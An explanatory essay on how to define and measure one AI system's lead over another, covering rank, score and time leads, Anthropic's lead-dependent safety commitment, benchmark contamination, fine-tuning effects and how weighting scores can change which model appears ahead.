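# How to measure a lead in AI capability

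## What it means for one AI system to be ahead of another

A lead in AI capability is the margin by which one system performs better than another across the tasks people use them for. Developers claim leads when they release products, and governments treat them as a matter of national strategy. But a lead has no agreed unit, and people often use the word to mean different things.

The systems being compared are mostly large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to answer questions, write software and carry out longer tasks. The usual way to compare two of them is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark might hold 500 mathematics problems, each with one correct answer, and score a model by the share it solves. Such a benchmark measures one kind of mathematics at one level of difficulty. Once the best systems all score around 98%, researchers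 call the benchmark saturated, meaning that it no longer separates those systems, because the small differences that remain may reflect chance or mistakes in the answer key.

The frontier is the best performance any system has achieved up to a given date. Different systems can be at the frontier on different benchmarks.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model. It changes the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. If a developer fine-tunes a model on problems that resemble those in a benchmark, its score on that benchmark may rise by more than its general ability does.

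Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and fine-tune it. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which built some versions of its R1 model on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service, and the developer decides who gets access and on what terms.

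### Three kinds of lead

Suppose two developers, P and Q, keep releasing models, and a benchmark scores the models from 0 to 100. The simplest claim is that P ranks higher, meaning that its best model scores higher than Q's. Rank doesn't show how far ahead P is, but a score lead does, because it is the difference between their best models on some scale of performance. A time lead is how long Q takes to reach a level of performance after P has reached it.

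| Date | P's best score | Q's best score | Score lead | Q reaches P's score in | Time lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 60 | 55 | 5 points | November 2025 | 10 months |
| January 2026 | 90 | 70 | 20 points | March 2026 | 2 months |

P ranks first on both dates, but its score lead has quadrupled from 5 points to 20, while its time lead has shrunk from ten months to two. The time lead shrank because Q was improving faster. In general, the time lead equals the score lead divided by the follower's average speed until it catches up. Q improved by half a point a month during 2025, so it needed ten months to gain 5 points. In early 2026 it improved by ten points a month, so it needed only two months to gain 20.

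Which measure is useful depends on who is using it. A company that wants to buy the better model today has little use for a time lead. A government that wants to know how long it has before a rival obtains a dangerous capability needs an estimate of the time lead, which a score lead does not provide. The time lead is also the hardest of these measures to observe. Nobody knows how long Q will take to reach P's current level until Q has reached it, so any statement about today's time lead is either a forecast or a measurement of an earlier gap.

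### A lead in what, and whose lead

People also say "ahead in AI" when they mean something other than capability. Computing power is the most common substitute, because it is an input that can be counted. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that the United States has access to about ten times as much AI computing power as China, and that this advantage gives American models a lead of about eight months. IFP puts the American advantage in producing AI computing power at 50 to 100 times. It attributes the difference between the two figures to approved sales of American chips to China, smuggling, gaps in the rules for chip factories, and Chinese companies' use of cloud services. The size of a country's lead therefore depends on whether one measures the computing power it produces, the computing power it has access to, or the capability of its models.

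Revenue and adoption can also diverge from capability. Arbel and Tokson point out that users care about cost, speed, style and reliability, and do not all choose the most capable system. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which they quote, predicts that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards. This prediction concerns adoption, for which a benchmark score is at best indirect evidence.

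A lead can belong to a model, a developer or a country. A model keeps its lead until a better model appears, which may come from the same developer. A developer's lead depends on everything it has built, including unreleased systems. A country's lead usually means that its companies' best models are better than those of another country's companies, but it can be hard to attribute a model to one country. According to IFP, the White House has asserted that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, the best Chinese model at the time, on advanced Nvidia chips that it used through cloud services in Thailand. The model counts towards China's position, even though by this account it was trained on American hardware in a third country.

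### A safety commitment that depends on a lead

For at least one developer, these distinctions matter to safety policy as well as to business. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has a voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks from AI. The October 2024 version kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced this with commitments that partly depend on competitors.

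Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If one developer stops to add safeguards and the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from an AI governance research centre, lists a second justification, which is that the old rules gave Anthropic an incentive not to find that a model had crossed a capability threshold, because that finding could trigger very burdensome measures or even a pause.

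The relevant passage is in an appendix on competitors, under the heading "Anthropic in the lead". It applies if Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". In that case, Anthropic promises to require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

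The policy doesn't define "significant lead" or "soon", and it specifies no benchmark, number of points or number of months for a lead. It does define a "highly capable" model as one that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, excellent research teams in fields such as energy, weapons development or AI itself. For now, Anthropic tests this only for AI research, by asking whether the model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

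The clause is about a time lead at one particular level of capability, so a higher average score than competitors would not satisfy it. Measuring that lead requires forecasting how long a competitor will need to build a model that crosses the same threshold, which depends on other companies' unfinished work. Anthropic needs clear evidence of its lead before the duty to delay begins, but the duty ends as soon as Anthropic stops believing in the lead. Poor measurement therefore weakens the commitment, because if nobody can tell how far ahead Anthropic is, it has no clear evidence that competitors are far behind, and the duty never begins. Anthropic concedes in the same appendix that it will often lack the information to determine whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgment.

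Anthropic has also committed to delay when it does not lead, if all competitors with comparable models can make strong safety arguments and its own safeguards fall short of theirs. A revision in April 2026 made explicit that the company may pause in other circumstances too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, keeps that statement and the clause about having a lead, but still does not define the lead.

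The July version changes the threshold for a highly capable model in a way that makes measurement matter more. A model now crosses it if Anthropic's models could replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost. A model also crosses it if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate of progress of "aggregate capabilities" and automated research is a plausible cause. The rate must be double both what Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate sustained over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. To apply this second test, Anthropic needs a scale of general capability on which equal distances mean equal progress. Even simpler judgments have proved difficult. When it assessed Claude Opus 4.6 against an earlier threshold for automated research, Anthropic (2026) wrote that confidently ruling out the threshold was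 becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

*“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model for four months in 2026 for safety reasons. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result (quoted in *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches). On 30 November, Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). According to Tech Trenches, it also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or can check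 the delay. The several-month lead is similarly hard to check, because it is Anthropic's own estimate.

### The dispute over the word "race"

IFP argues that the United States should extend its AI lead over China, for safety as much as for advantage. A longer lead would give the country leverage in international negotiations and time to prepare its defences against new capabilities. It would also let American companies move computing power from automated AI research, in which AI is used to develop better AI, to research on security and alignment. IFP mainly proposes tightening controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, protecting model parameters from theft, and acting against distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. It cites an American industry estimate that stopping unauthorised distillation could add about seven months to the lead, and it thinks that all the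 measures together might, in the best case, extend the lead to more than two years. The seven-month estimate deserves some caution because the industry has a commercial interest in stopping distillation.

Arbel and Tokson reject the assumption, behind much of the political argument, that AI competition is a race. The contest to reach the Moon had a finish line, but AI competition has no point at which one side has won, unless that side uses a temporary advantage to disable its rival for good. They also argue that knowledge about AI spreads too quickly for a lead to last. In 2017 Google published the design of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. It disclosed little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that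 the approach worked, and DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later.

Arbel and Tokson conclude from such cases that a leader who speeds up often causes its competitors to speed up too. The cases show that time leads in AI have been short, but they show less clearly that acceleration makes them shorter. Suppose Q copies whatever P did eight months earlier. If P doubles its speed, Q doubles its speed eight months later. The time lead stays at eight months, but the score lead doubles, because Q now trails by eight months of faster progress. The performance gap can therefore widen even when knowledge leaks to competitors. The o1 case comes closest to showing that acceleration shortens time leads because, in Arbel and Tokson's account, the release shifted the contest from computing power, where the United States was ahead, to algorithms, where Chinese developers could innovate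 for themselves.

They also note that leads have lasted for decades in stealth aircraft and in the most advanced form of lithography, the process that prints circuits onto chips. Those leads rest on factories, capital and manufacturing experience that outsiders cannot copy from a paper. IFP also points to advantages of this kind, and Arbel and Tokson accept that a durable American lead might come from chips, data centres and electricity. But they deny that such a lead is worth giving up ordinary cost-benefit analysis of regulation.

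How much a small lead matters depends largely on whether it would grow without limit once AI systems improve their own successors. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and power, which would let a follower catch up once its own systems start improving their successors. IFP is uncertain. It notes that independent measurements up to August 2026 showed no recent acceleration in capabilities, but it takes the possibility of acceleration seriously enough to prepare for it.

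The spread of knowledge from leaders to followers can even be an argument for a slower pace. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream. If American companies hold new models back for six months longer, their followers have six months' less material to learn from, and the gap may hardly change. ChinaTalk expects a cut in American computing power to reduce the lead more, but doubts that it would eliminate it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts part of the argument about leakage, writing that a leading company can do more to pull others towards better safety practices, but that being ahead also speeds up the field.

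All of these arguments depend on a lead of some definite size, and Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be, and how long it would last. The first question is hard to answer even for two models that anyone can test. If one scores higher on mathematics and programming, and the other on biology and questions about long documents, both developers can truthfully claim first place. More tests alone will not settle the matter, because somebody has to choose the tests and decide how much each should count, and no test covers everything the two systems can do.

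## Testing a model on many tasks without training it for them

If one benchmark favours P and another favours Q, researchers can compare the two models on a task ensemble, a collection of many tasks or benchmarks chosen to represent general performance. But a larger collection helps little if each developer can enter a different, specially trained version of its model for every test. One proposal for measuring a lead therefore requires each model to take all the tests as it is, without fine-tuning for any of them.

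1. A lead in general capability is a lead across many tasks.
2. A score obtained after fine-tuning for a task reflects the effort spent on that task as well as the model.
3. A fair comparison therefore tests models as they stand, on a broad task ensemble.

*What Does a Harness Repair?* (October 2026) illustrates how far fine-tuning for one task can distort a comparison. Its experiment compares Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, with a version fine-tuned for research on ageing, using data from an American health survey.

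| Test | Original model | Fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Health-survey questions | 21.7% | 63.1% |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects) | 38.4% | 22.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 70.0% | 6.6% |
| Average of the three | 43.4% | 30.6% |

The original model leads by 13 points on the average of all three tests, but the health questions alone would put the fine-tuned version far ahead. The fine-tuned version had been trained on questions in the same format from other years of the survey, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of those questions from everything else that changed in training. The experiment shows that a model can improve a lot on a narrow task while getting much worse in general, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

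### How OpenAI tested GPT-3

OpenAI ran an early large-scale test of this kind in 2020, when it introduced its language model GPT-3. Until then, researchers usually started with a pretrained model, which had learned to predict text from a large collection of documents, and fine-tuned it on thousands or even hundreds of thousands of examples of a single task.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, gave several reasons to stop fine-tuning a model for each task. Collecting a large set of examples for every new task is expensive, and people usually need only a short instruction or a couple of examples. Fine-tuning on narrow data also lets a model exploit accidental patterns in that data. A fine-tuned model may therefore match human scores on a benchmark while being much worse than people at the underlying task.

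Brown and colleagues left GPT-3's parameters unchanged and described each task in the model's input. They defined three settings:

- In zero-shot testing, the input contains an instruction, such as "Translate English to French", and the word to translate.
- In one-shot testing, it also contains one worked example.
- In few-shot testing, it contains as many worked examples as fit, typically between 10 and 100.

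Zero-shot testing is the strictest setting, but it can be unfairly hard. For example, someone asked to make a table of world records for the 200 metres would not know what format to use. Brown and colleagues thought that one-shot testing, and sometimes zero-shot testing, gave the fairest comparison with people, but they emphasised the few-shot results, many of which came close to the best fine-tuned systems' results.

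The table shows GPT-3's scores, in per cent, on six of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Supply the last word of a passage | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| TriviaQA | Answer trivia questions | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| StoryCloze | Choose the ending of a short story | 83.2 | 84.7 | 87.7 | 91.8 |
| HellaSwag | Choose the ending of a story or set of instructions | 78.9 | 78.1 | 79.3 | 85.6 |
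| WebQuestions | Answer factual questions | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 45.5 |
| Natural Questions | Answer factual questions | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |

Fine-tuned systems kept their lead on four of the six. On the three question-answering benchmarks, the best earlier system could look up documents, which GPT-3 could not. But a fine-tuned system without that help still scored 36.6% on Natural Questions, well above GPT-3. GPT-3 also struggled with ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, and with some tests of reading comprehension. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a survey of the field, cited SuperGLUE, a suite of language-understanding tests, and SQuAD2, a reading test, as tests on which GPT-3 did not beat specially trained systems.

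A buyer who needed only one of these tasks would therefore often have done better with a specialised system. GPT-3 was unusual because one set of parameters produced all its scores. Brown and colleagues averaged accuracy over 42 benchmarks, separately for each setting and for eight versions of the model, from 125 million parameters to 175 billion. The averages rose with size, and the few-shot average rose fastest. This is close to the proposed measure, but OpenAI used it to compare larger and smaller versions of its own model rather than to measure a lead over anyone else. Brown and colleagues also warned that the average was not "a rigorous or meaningful benchmark in itself".

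### Putting GPT-3's scores on a common scale

One reason for the warning is that raw scores don't share a scale. A program that guesses at random scores 50% on StoryCloze, which offers two endings, and 25% on HellaSwag, which offers four. On TriviaQA it scores close to zero, because it has to produce the answer itself. A common correction measures how far a model has come from guessing towards the highest achievable score:

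normalised score = (score − guessing score) / (maximum score − guessing score)

If the maximum is 100%, GPT-3's normalised few-shot score on StoryCloze is (87.7 − 50) / (100 − 50), or about 75%. Its normalised scores on HellaSwag and TriviaQA are 72% and 71%. The raw scores on the three tests differed by as much as 16 points, but the normalised scores differ by only about 4. Normalising also changes the size of a lead. The best fine-tuned system led GPT-3 by 4 points on StoryCloze, which becomes 8 points on the normalised scale.

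The maximum score is partly a matter of judgement. One can set it slightly above the human score, on the assumption that people make some mistakes and the answer key contains a few errors. Translation is usually scored with BLEU, which measures how much of a translation's wording overlaps with a human reference. No translation can be expected to reach 100, so anyone who normalises BLEU scores has to guess the maximum.

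A plain average also gives most weight to whichever skill has the most benchmarks. GPT-3's tests fall into eleven categories with an average of between four and five benchmarks each, but arithmetic has ten. The smaller models could hardly do arithmetic, and scores rose steeply in the largest ones, which looks like a general acceleration in the plain average. Averaging within each category first, and then across categories, reduces the weight of arithmetic to one eleventh and makes the acceleration much weaker. But equal weights for categories are odd too, because the whole of SuperGLUE then counts as much as one set of word analogies from the SAT, an American university entrance test. Weighting can therefore change how fast progress appears to be, as well as who appears to be ahead.

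### The case for breadth, and its limits

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that evaluators should measure generality instead of intelligence. They define generality as a model's expected performance over a distribution of tasks:

E_G(M) = E_{t∼Q}[f_M(t)]

Here f_M(t) is the score of model M on task t, between 0 and 1, and Q specifies how likely each task is to come up. If 70% of the tasks are writing and 30% are programming, and a model scores 0.9 on writing and 0.5 on programming, its generality is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78.

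This definition doesn't assume that a hidden quality called intelligence explains the scores, or that one list of tasks will always be right. Dhar and colleagues imagine engineers who build robots for handball, badminton and polo. An engineer who assumes that only handball and badminton matter builds a robot that fails at polo. Fixed benchmarks create the same risk for AI developers, who may improve the tested skills and neglect the rest.

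They also show that the bound on the error in predicting performance shrinks by about the square root of the number of tasks. With 25 tasks, the bound would be five times tighter than with one. This assumes that the tasks are a random sample from Q. Benchmarks are far from a random sample, because researchers choose tasks that are easy to score and hard enough to separate current systems.

Even an exact average success rate can hide important differences between models. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard. One model solves every easy task and no hard ones, while another solves half of each. Both average 50%, but if all the tasks become hard, the first model solves none and the second still solves half. Dhar and colleagues conclude that an evaluation should record how success changes with difficulty. They propose a second measure of generality, the inverse of the spread of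 a model's successes along a scale of difficulty, so a model with a smaller spread counts as more general.

This second measure isn't enough to identify a leader. Suppose one model solves every task up to difficulty 2 and none beyond, and another does the same up to difficulty 4. The second model can do everything the first can and more, but because its successes are spread over a wider range of difficulty, the formula of Dhar and colleagues gives it a generality of 0.43, against 1.22 for the weaker model. The formula measures how evenly a model performs up to its limit, so identifying a leader also requires a measure of where that limit lies.

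A more basic objection is that the lead people care about may be narrow. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, addresses models that could automate AI research. Suppose P is 2 points ahead of Q in nine fields, and Q is 15 points ahead of P in AI research. P's average is 0.3 points higher. But if Q's developer can use Q to build better models, Q's narrow lead may soon become a lead in everything, while P's advantage in the other nine fields has no such effect. A government worried about cyberattacks has a similar reason to care more about one skill than about the average.

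It is therefore sound to define general capability as performance across many tasks, but general capability is not always the right thing to measure. A broad average suits questions about a technology that people will use for many purposes, including ones nobody has listed. A separate measurement is more informative for a specific danger, or for one skill that speeds up all the others.

### What prompting leaves out

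The case against fine-tuning assumes that a model's score without it fairly reflects what the model can do. The machine-learning practitioner nostalgebraist (2020) disagreed in a critique of the GPT-3 paper written within days of its release. He compared GPT-3's results on SuperGLUE to the work of someone with a "dominant hand tied behind its back". He thought language models had already learned a great deal about language, and that fine-tuning, even on a small set of examples, was a better way to use that knowledge than few-shot prompting. In his own work, he got better results by spending a few days preparing examples of the exact problem than he could get without them.

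In the discussion that followed, a commenter pointed to WiC, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Another user had closed half the gap on that test by rewriting the prompt, without any fine-tuning. This supports the claim that the published scores understated GPT-3's ability. It also weakens the argument for testing without fine-tuning, because effort on a particular task can raise the score through the prompt as well as through training.

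When Brown and colleagues presented the LAMBADA task as filling in a blank, with several examples, GPT-3's accuracy rose by 10 points and the smallest model's fell by almost 20. The gap between them widened by nearly 30 points, although neither model had changed. A score lead measured by prompting is therefore a lead under a particular prompt, and different prompts may suit different models.

The scoring rule can also understate a model's ability. *Predictions for GPT-N*, an analysis of how GPT-3's scores grew with model size, forecast little further improvement in translation. A commenter who used GPT-3 for languages objected that BLEU, which scores a translation by its word overlap with a reference translation, misses much of what makes a translation good. The commenter had seen GPT-3 carry over tone and dialect, resolve ambiguous pronouns and explain cultural references, which word overlap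 can hardly measure. These were one user's impressions, made without a controlled comparison.

How people use a model determines whether its score with or without fine-tuning is the relevant one. nostalgebraist had assumed that nobody would rely on few-shot prompting in practice. In a later review of his own post, he admitted that OpenAI had meant it seriously and that its release of a service built around prompting had surprised him. People who use a model through a chat window or a developer's service mostly give it instructions, so a test without fine-tuning is realistic for them. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents will get different results, so it should compare the candidates after fine-tuning. An assessment of how dangerous an open-weight model could be should also test it after fine-tuning, since its users can fine-tune it.

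### Models that have practised before the test

In 2020, a tester who didn't change GPT-3's parameters could reasonably say that the model hadn't been trained for the task. This is much harder to say of current models, because developers may have trained them for the task before release. After pretraining, developers now train their models extensively to follow instructions, reason through problems and operate software. Much of this training uses tasks that resemble benchmarks, and some of it is designed with benchmarks in mind.

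*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes 1,535 training tasks for models that work through a computer's command line. It also describes a check for problems copied or closely paraphrased from 3,251 items in 12 groups of benchmarks. One of these groups is Terminal-Bench, which also tests command-line work. The check is a sensible precaution against memorised answers, but a training task can pass it and still give the model practice in the kind of work that the benchmark measures.

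Developers can aim pretraining at benchmarks too. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) presents a method that converts benchmark questions and a sample of web documents into lists of numbers, with similar texts close together, and scores each document by its closeness to the questions. A second program learns to predict these scores, then scores the billions of remaining documents. The developer pretrains the model on the documents with the best scores, which prepares it for the tests without any fine-tuning.

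Prior exposure to a task undermines the usual interpretation of zero-shot and few-shot scores. *Task Contamination* (2023) points out that such tests fairly measure a model's capacity to learn only if it has not seen the task before. If it has seen examples in training, its score gives a false impression of what it can do with a new task. Brown and colleagues used "few-shot" for the number of examples in the input and left open whether the model was learning a new task or recognising a familiar one.

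In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied how this affects comparisons between models. They use "training on the test task" for any practice that draws on knowledge of the evaluation tasks during training. They don't regard it as cheating, unlike training on the test questions themselves, and a developer may have good reasons for it. But it is a problem for comparisons because some developers do more of it than others.

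Their remedy is to fine-tune every model on the same task data before the test. Suppose an older model scores 50% on a multiple-choice exam and a newer one scores 62%. The newer model may be more capable, or it may have seen thousands more multiple-choice questions. If both then train on the same large set of practice questions, the older model might rise to 64% and the newer one to 65%, which would mean that most of the original 12-point lead came from practice. If the gap stayed near 12 points, practice would be a poor explanation for it.

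Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues applied the method to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and plotted each model's accuracy against the amount of computation used to pretrain it. As released, newer models scored higher than older ones for the same amount of computation, and so appeared to use it better. After the adjustment, old and new models followed the same curve. Apparently sudden gains in ability at a certain size also largely disappeared, because accuracy began to rise at much smaller sizes once the models had been trained on the task. The researchers argue that one family of models may look superior to another only because its developer trained it more on the test task.

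Newer models lost only the additional advantage they seemed to have at an equal amount of computation. A model pretrained with ten times the computation still did better, so the result doesn't mean that newer models were no better. The first version of the paper dates from July 2024, before OpenAI's o1 and the later models trained to reason at length, so it can't show how much of the progress since then has come from practice.

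In a follow-up, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended the method from individual benchmarks to model rankings across many benchmarks. They fine-tuned 61 models in the same way for each of 24 benchmarks. When the models were tested as released, the rankings often contradicted each other, even between benchmarks meant to measure similar skills. After fine-tuning, the rankings agreed much better, and within a single family of models they agreed almost perfectly.

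Zhang and colleagues also found that the table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, became "essentially rank one". In a table of rank one, every row is a multiple of every other row. If model P scores 80 and 40 on two benchmarks and model Q scores 60 on the first, Q must score 30 on the second, because all its scores are three quarters of P's. A single number per model is then enough to show which model is ahead and by what proportion. Where one model leads in mathematics and another in biology, the difference may therefore reflect how their developers prepared them more than what each could achieve.

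Preparing models equally requires suitable training data for each benchmark and permission to fine-tune each model. Outsiders have that permission for open-weight models but often lack it for closed ones. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) removes the need for training data by using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better outputs, to familiarise each model with the task at the time of the test. Model rankings on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, differed considerably when the models were tested directly, and this procedure brought them closer together. Where two benchmarks already agreed, they still agreed afterwards. But the method changes the model, so outsiders often can't use it on closed models.

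A model that can handle an unfamiliar kind of task without practice offers its users a real advantage, but giving every model equal preparation may remove that advantage from the comparison. Zhang and colleagues accept that direct testing remains useful for judging how a model performs when people first deploy it. Their method estimates what the model could achieve after adaptation.

### Skill and the efficiency of learning

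All these tests, before or after equal preparation, measure how well a model performs. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that this is the wrong thing to measure. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what was built into it, how much experience it has had, and how different the new tasks are from the old ones. ARC Prize, which runs benchmarks based on his ideas, explains that developers with unlimited training data can train a system to be as skilled as they like. That skill is then weak evidence of how the system would cope with something new.

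Suppose two systems both solve 80% of a set of puzzles, one after a thousand practice puzzles and the other after ten million. They are equally skilled, but the first is far ahead by Chollet's measure, provided it started with no other advantages. His benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), is designed to limit such advantages. In its original tasks, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must find the rule that turns one grid into the other. This requires only the kind of knowledge that people have from an early age.

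Few-shot testing makes it easy to record how much a model improves with each example in its input, but that improvement may not measure learning efficiency. Brown and colleagues found that larger models gained more from additional examples on a task that involved removing random symbols from words. But nostalgebraist pointed out that on SuperGLUE, GPT-3 improved with the first example and hardly at all afterwards. He was also puzzled by the arithmetic tests, which gave the model 50 solved problems. A system that knows how to add doesn't need 50 examples to see that the task is addition, so an improvement on these tests may show only that the model recognised what was being asked. He suggested separating learning from recognition by testing models on invented versions of arithmetic in which the symbols have new meanings.

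Dhar and colleagues reject ARC as a guide to overall capability. They found that models with higher ARC scores did not necessarily do better on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. This is good evidence that an ARC score can't replace a broad set of tests, but weaker evidence against Chollet, who never claimed that learning efficiently was the same as giving answers people prefer.

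Whether to measure a lead by skill or by learning efficiency depends on the purpose. A model that can design a weapon is dangerous however much data its developer needed to train it, and a customer has no reason to care about the amount of data either. Learning efficiency matters more for predicting who will be ahead on tasks that don't exist yet. But it is difficult to measure for commercial models, because Chollet's definition requires knowing a system's prior experience, and developers disclose little about their training data.

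### What "without fine-tuning" can mean in 2026

In practice, testing without fine-tuning is now a rule for the tester, who must use one released model, with the same parameters, for every test. The rule doesn't limit what the developer did beforehand. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), a paper on testing AI agents with tasks from animal research, explains that if researchers may choose how to train their agents, a comparison covers "the entire package of algorithm and curriculum combined". A comparison of released models likewise covers the models' design, their training data and practice tasks, and the developers' skill in using both.

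The rule still has some force, because the same model has to do every task. A developer could not combine the fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B's higher score on health questions with the original model's score on mathematics. Developers can try to avoid losing ability in one area while gaining in another by training for many benchmarks at once. The more varied the benchmarks are, the closer this comes to making the model better in general, which is the intended result. The rule fails when developers know all the tests and prepare only for those. A task ensemble therefore needs tasks that developers could not anticipate. ARC Prize describes the problems a general system should be able to handle in the same way.

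The rule should also cover how much effort testers put into prompts, because the wording changed GPT-3's results so much. Testers can fix the number of examples in advance and try the same number of prompts on every model. This is easier to enforce than a ban on practice, because testers only have to control what they do themselves.

Where access allows, testing both models again after equal preparation helps to interpret the first result. If P leads Q by 12 points as released but by only 1 point after equal preparation, P's lead is still real for anyone choosing a model today. But Q's developer could probably remove most of it with some extra training on the same kind of task, so the time lead is likely to be short. If P still leads by 12 points after equal preparation, Q's developer will need more than that kind of training to catch up, such as a larger model or a better training method.

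## Combining many scores into one

Fair tests of many skills produce a table of scores. To name a leader, we have to combine those scores into one overall result. Suppose we run models A and B on three tests under equal conditions.

| Test | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 80% | 60% |
| Mathematics | 60% | 65% |
| Vision (questions about images) | 40% | 58% |
| Plain mean | 60% | 61% |

B leads by one point on the mean and wins two of the three tests. A's developer might object that writing new programs and repairing old ones are different skills, and that each deserves its own test. If the testers split the coding test in two, and both models score the same on each half as they did on the whole, A's mean rises to 65% and B's falls to 60.75%. A now leads by more than four points, although neither model's answers have changed.

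The split raised coding's weight, meaning its share of the total score, from a third to a half. If mathematics and vision share the remaining weight equally, A leads whenever coding's weight is above about 36.5%, so raising it from a third by just over three percentage points is enough to change the leader.

The scale matters as well. A model that scores 80% succeeds four times for every failure, so its odds of success are 4 to 1. Statisticians often work with the natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds:

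log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the success rate. A rate of 50% gives log-odds of zero, and lower rates give negative values.

| Test | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1.386 | 0.405 |
| Mathematics | 0.405 | 0.619 |
| Vision | −0.405 | 0.323 |
| Plain mean | 0.462 | 0.449 |

On the log-odds scale, A leads narrowly when the original three tests are weighted equally. Improvements near the top of the range count for more in log-odds. A rise from 90% to 95% counts nearly four times as much as a rise from 50% to 55%, because it halves the errors. This favours A, whose largest advantage is on the test with the highest scores.

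### Why a percentage point has no fixed size

On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers stand for equal differences in the thing measured. Celsius is one, because going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase in temperature as going from 20 to 30. Percentages work well for counting correct answers, but people care about the skill behind the answers. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that equal steps in a score can correspond to very unequal steps in that skill.

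A gain of five percentage points can add almost none of a system's value or almost all of it, depending on the task and on where in the range the gain falls. An autopilot that makes the right control inputs 98% of the time is useless, and nearly all of its value comes from eliminating the last fraction of a per cent of errors. A system that makes scientific breakthroughs would be enormously valuable even if it succeeded in only a small percentage of attempts, and raising its success rate further would matter less.

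According to the essay, scores usually get the order right. A model that scores higher than another on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics. But an average also depends on the size of the gaps between scores. B beats A on the plain mean because its combined advantage of 23 points in mathematics and vision outweighs A's 20 points in coding, and this comparison makes sense only if a point is worth the same on all three tests.

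Log-odds don't solve the problem. Their meaning is clear, in that a model that scores 50% has twice the odds of success of a model that scores 33%. But having twice the odds of answering the questions on a mathematics test doesn't make a model twice as good at mathematics. The essay concludes that nobody knows the right transformation from scores to capability. The choice of transformation can affect who is ahead only when each model wins some of the tests. A transformation that preserves the order of scores can't change the winner of any single test, so a model that wins all of them stays ahead.

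### Leads that need no weights

One model dominates another if it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. Dominance is the only kind of lead that doesn't depend on how the tasks are weighted. If every task has a positive weight, the dominant model has the higher weighted total on any scale that preserves the order of the scores.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example of a combined score. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive range and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognitive abilities into ten domains, following a theory that psychologists developed from over a century of research on human test scores. Each domain is worth up to ten points.

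| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total out of 100 | 27 | 57 |

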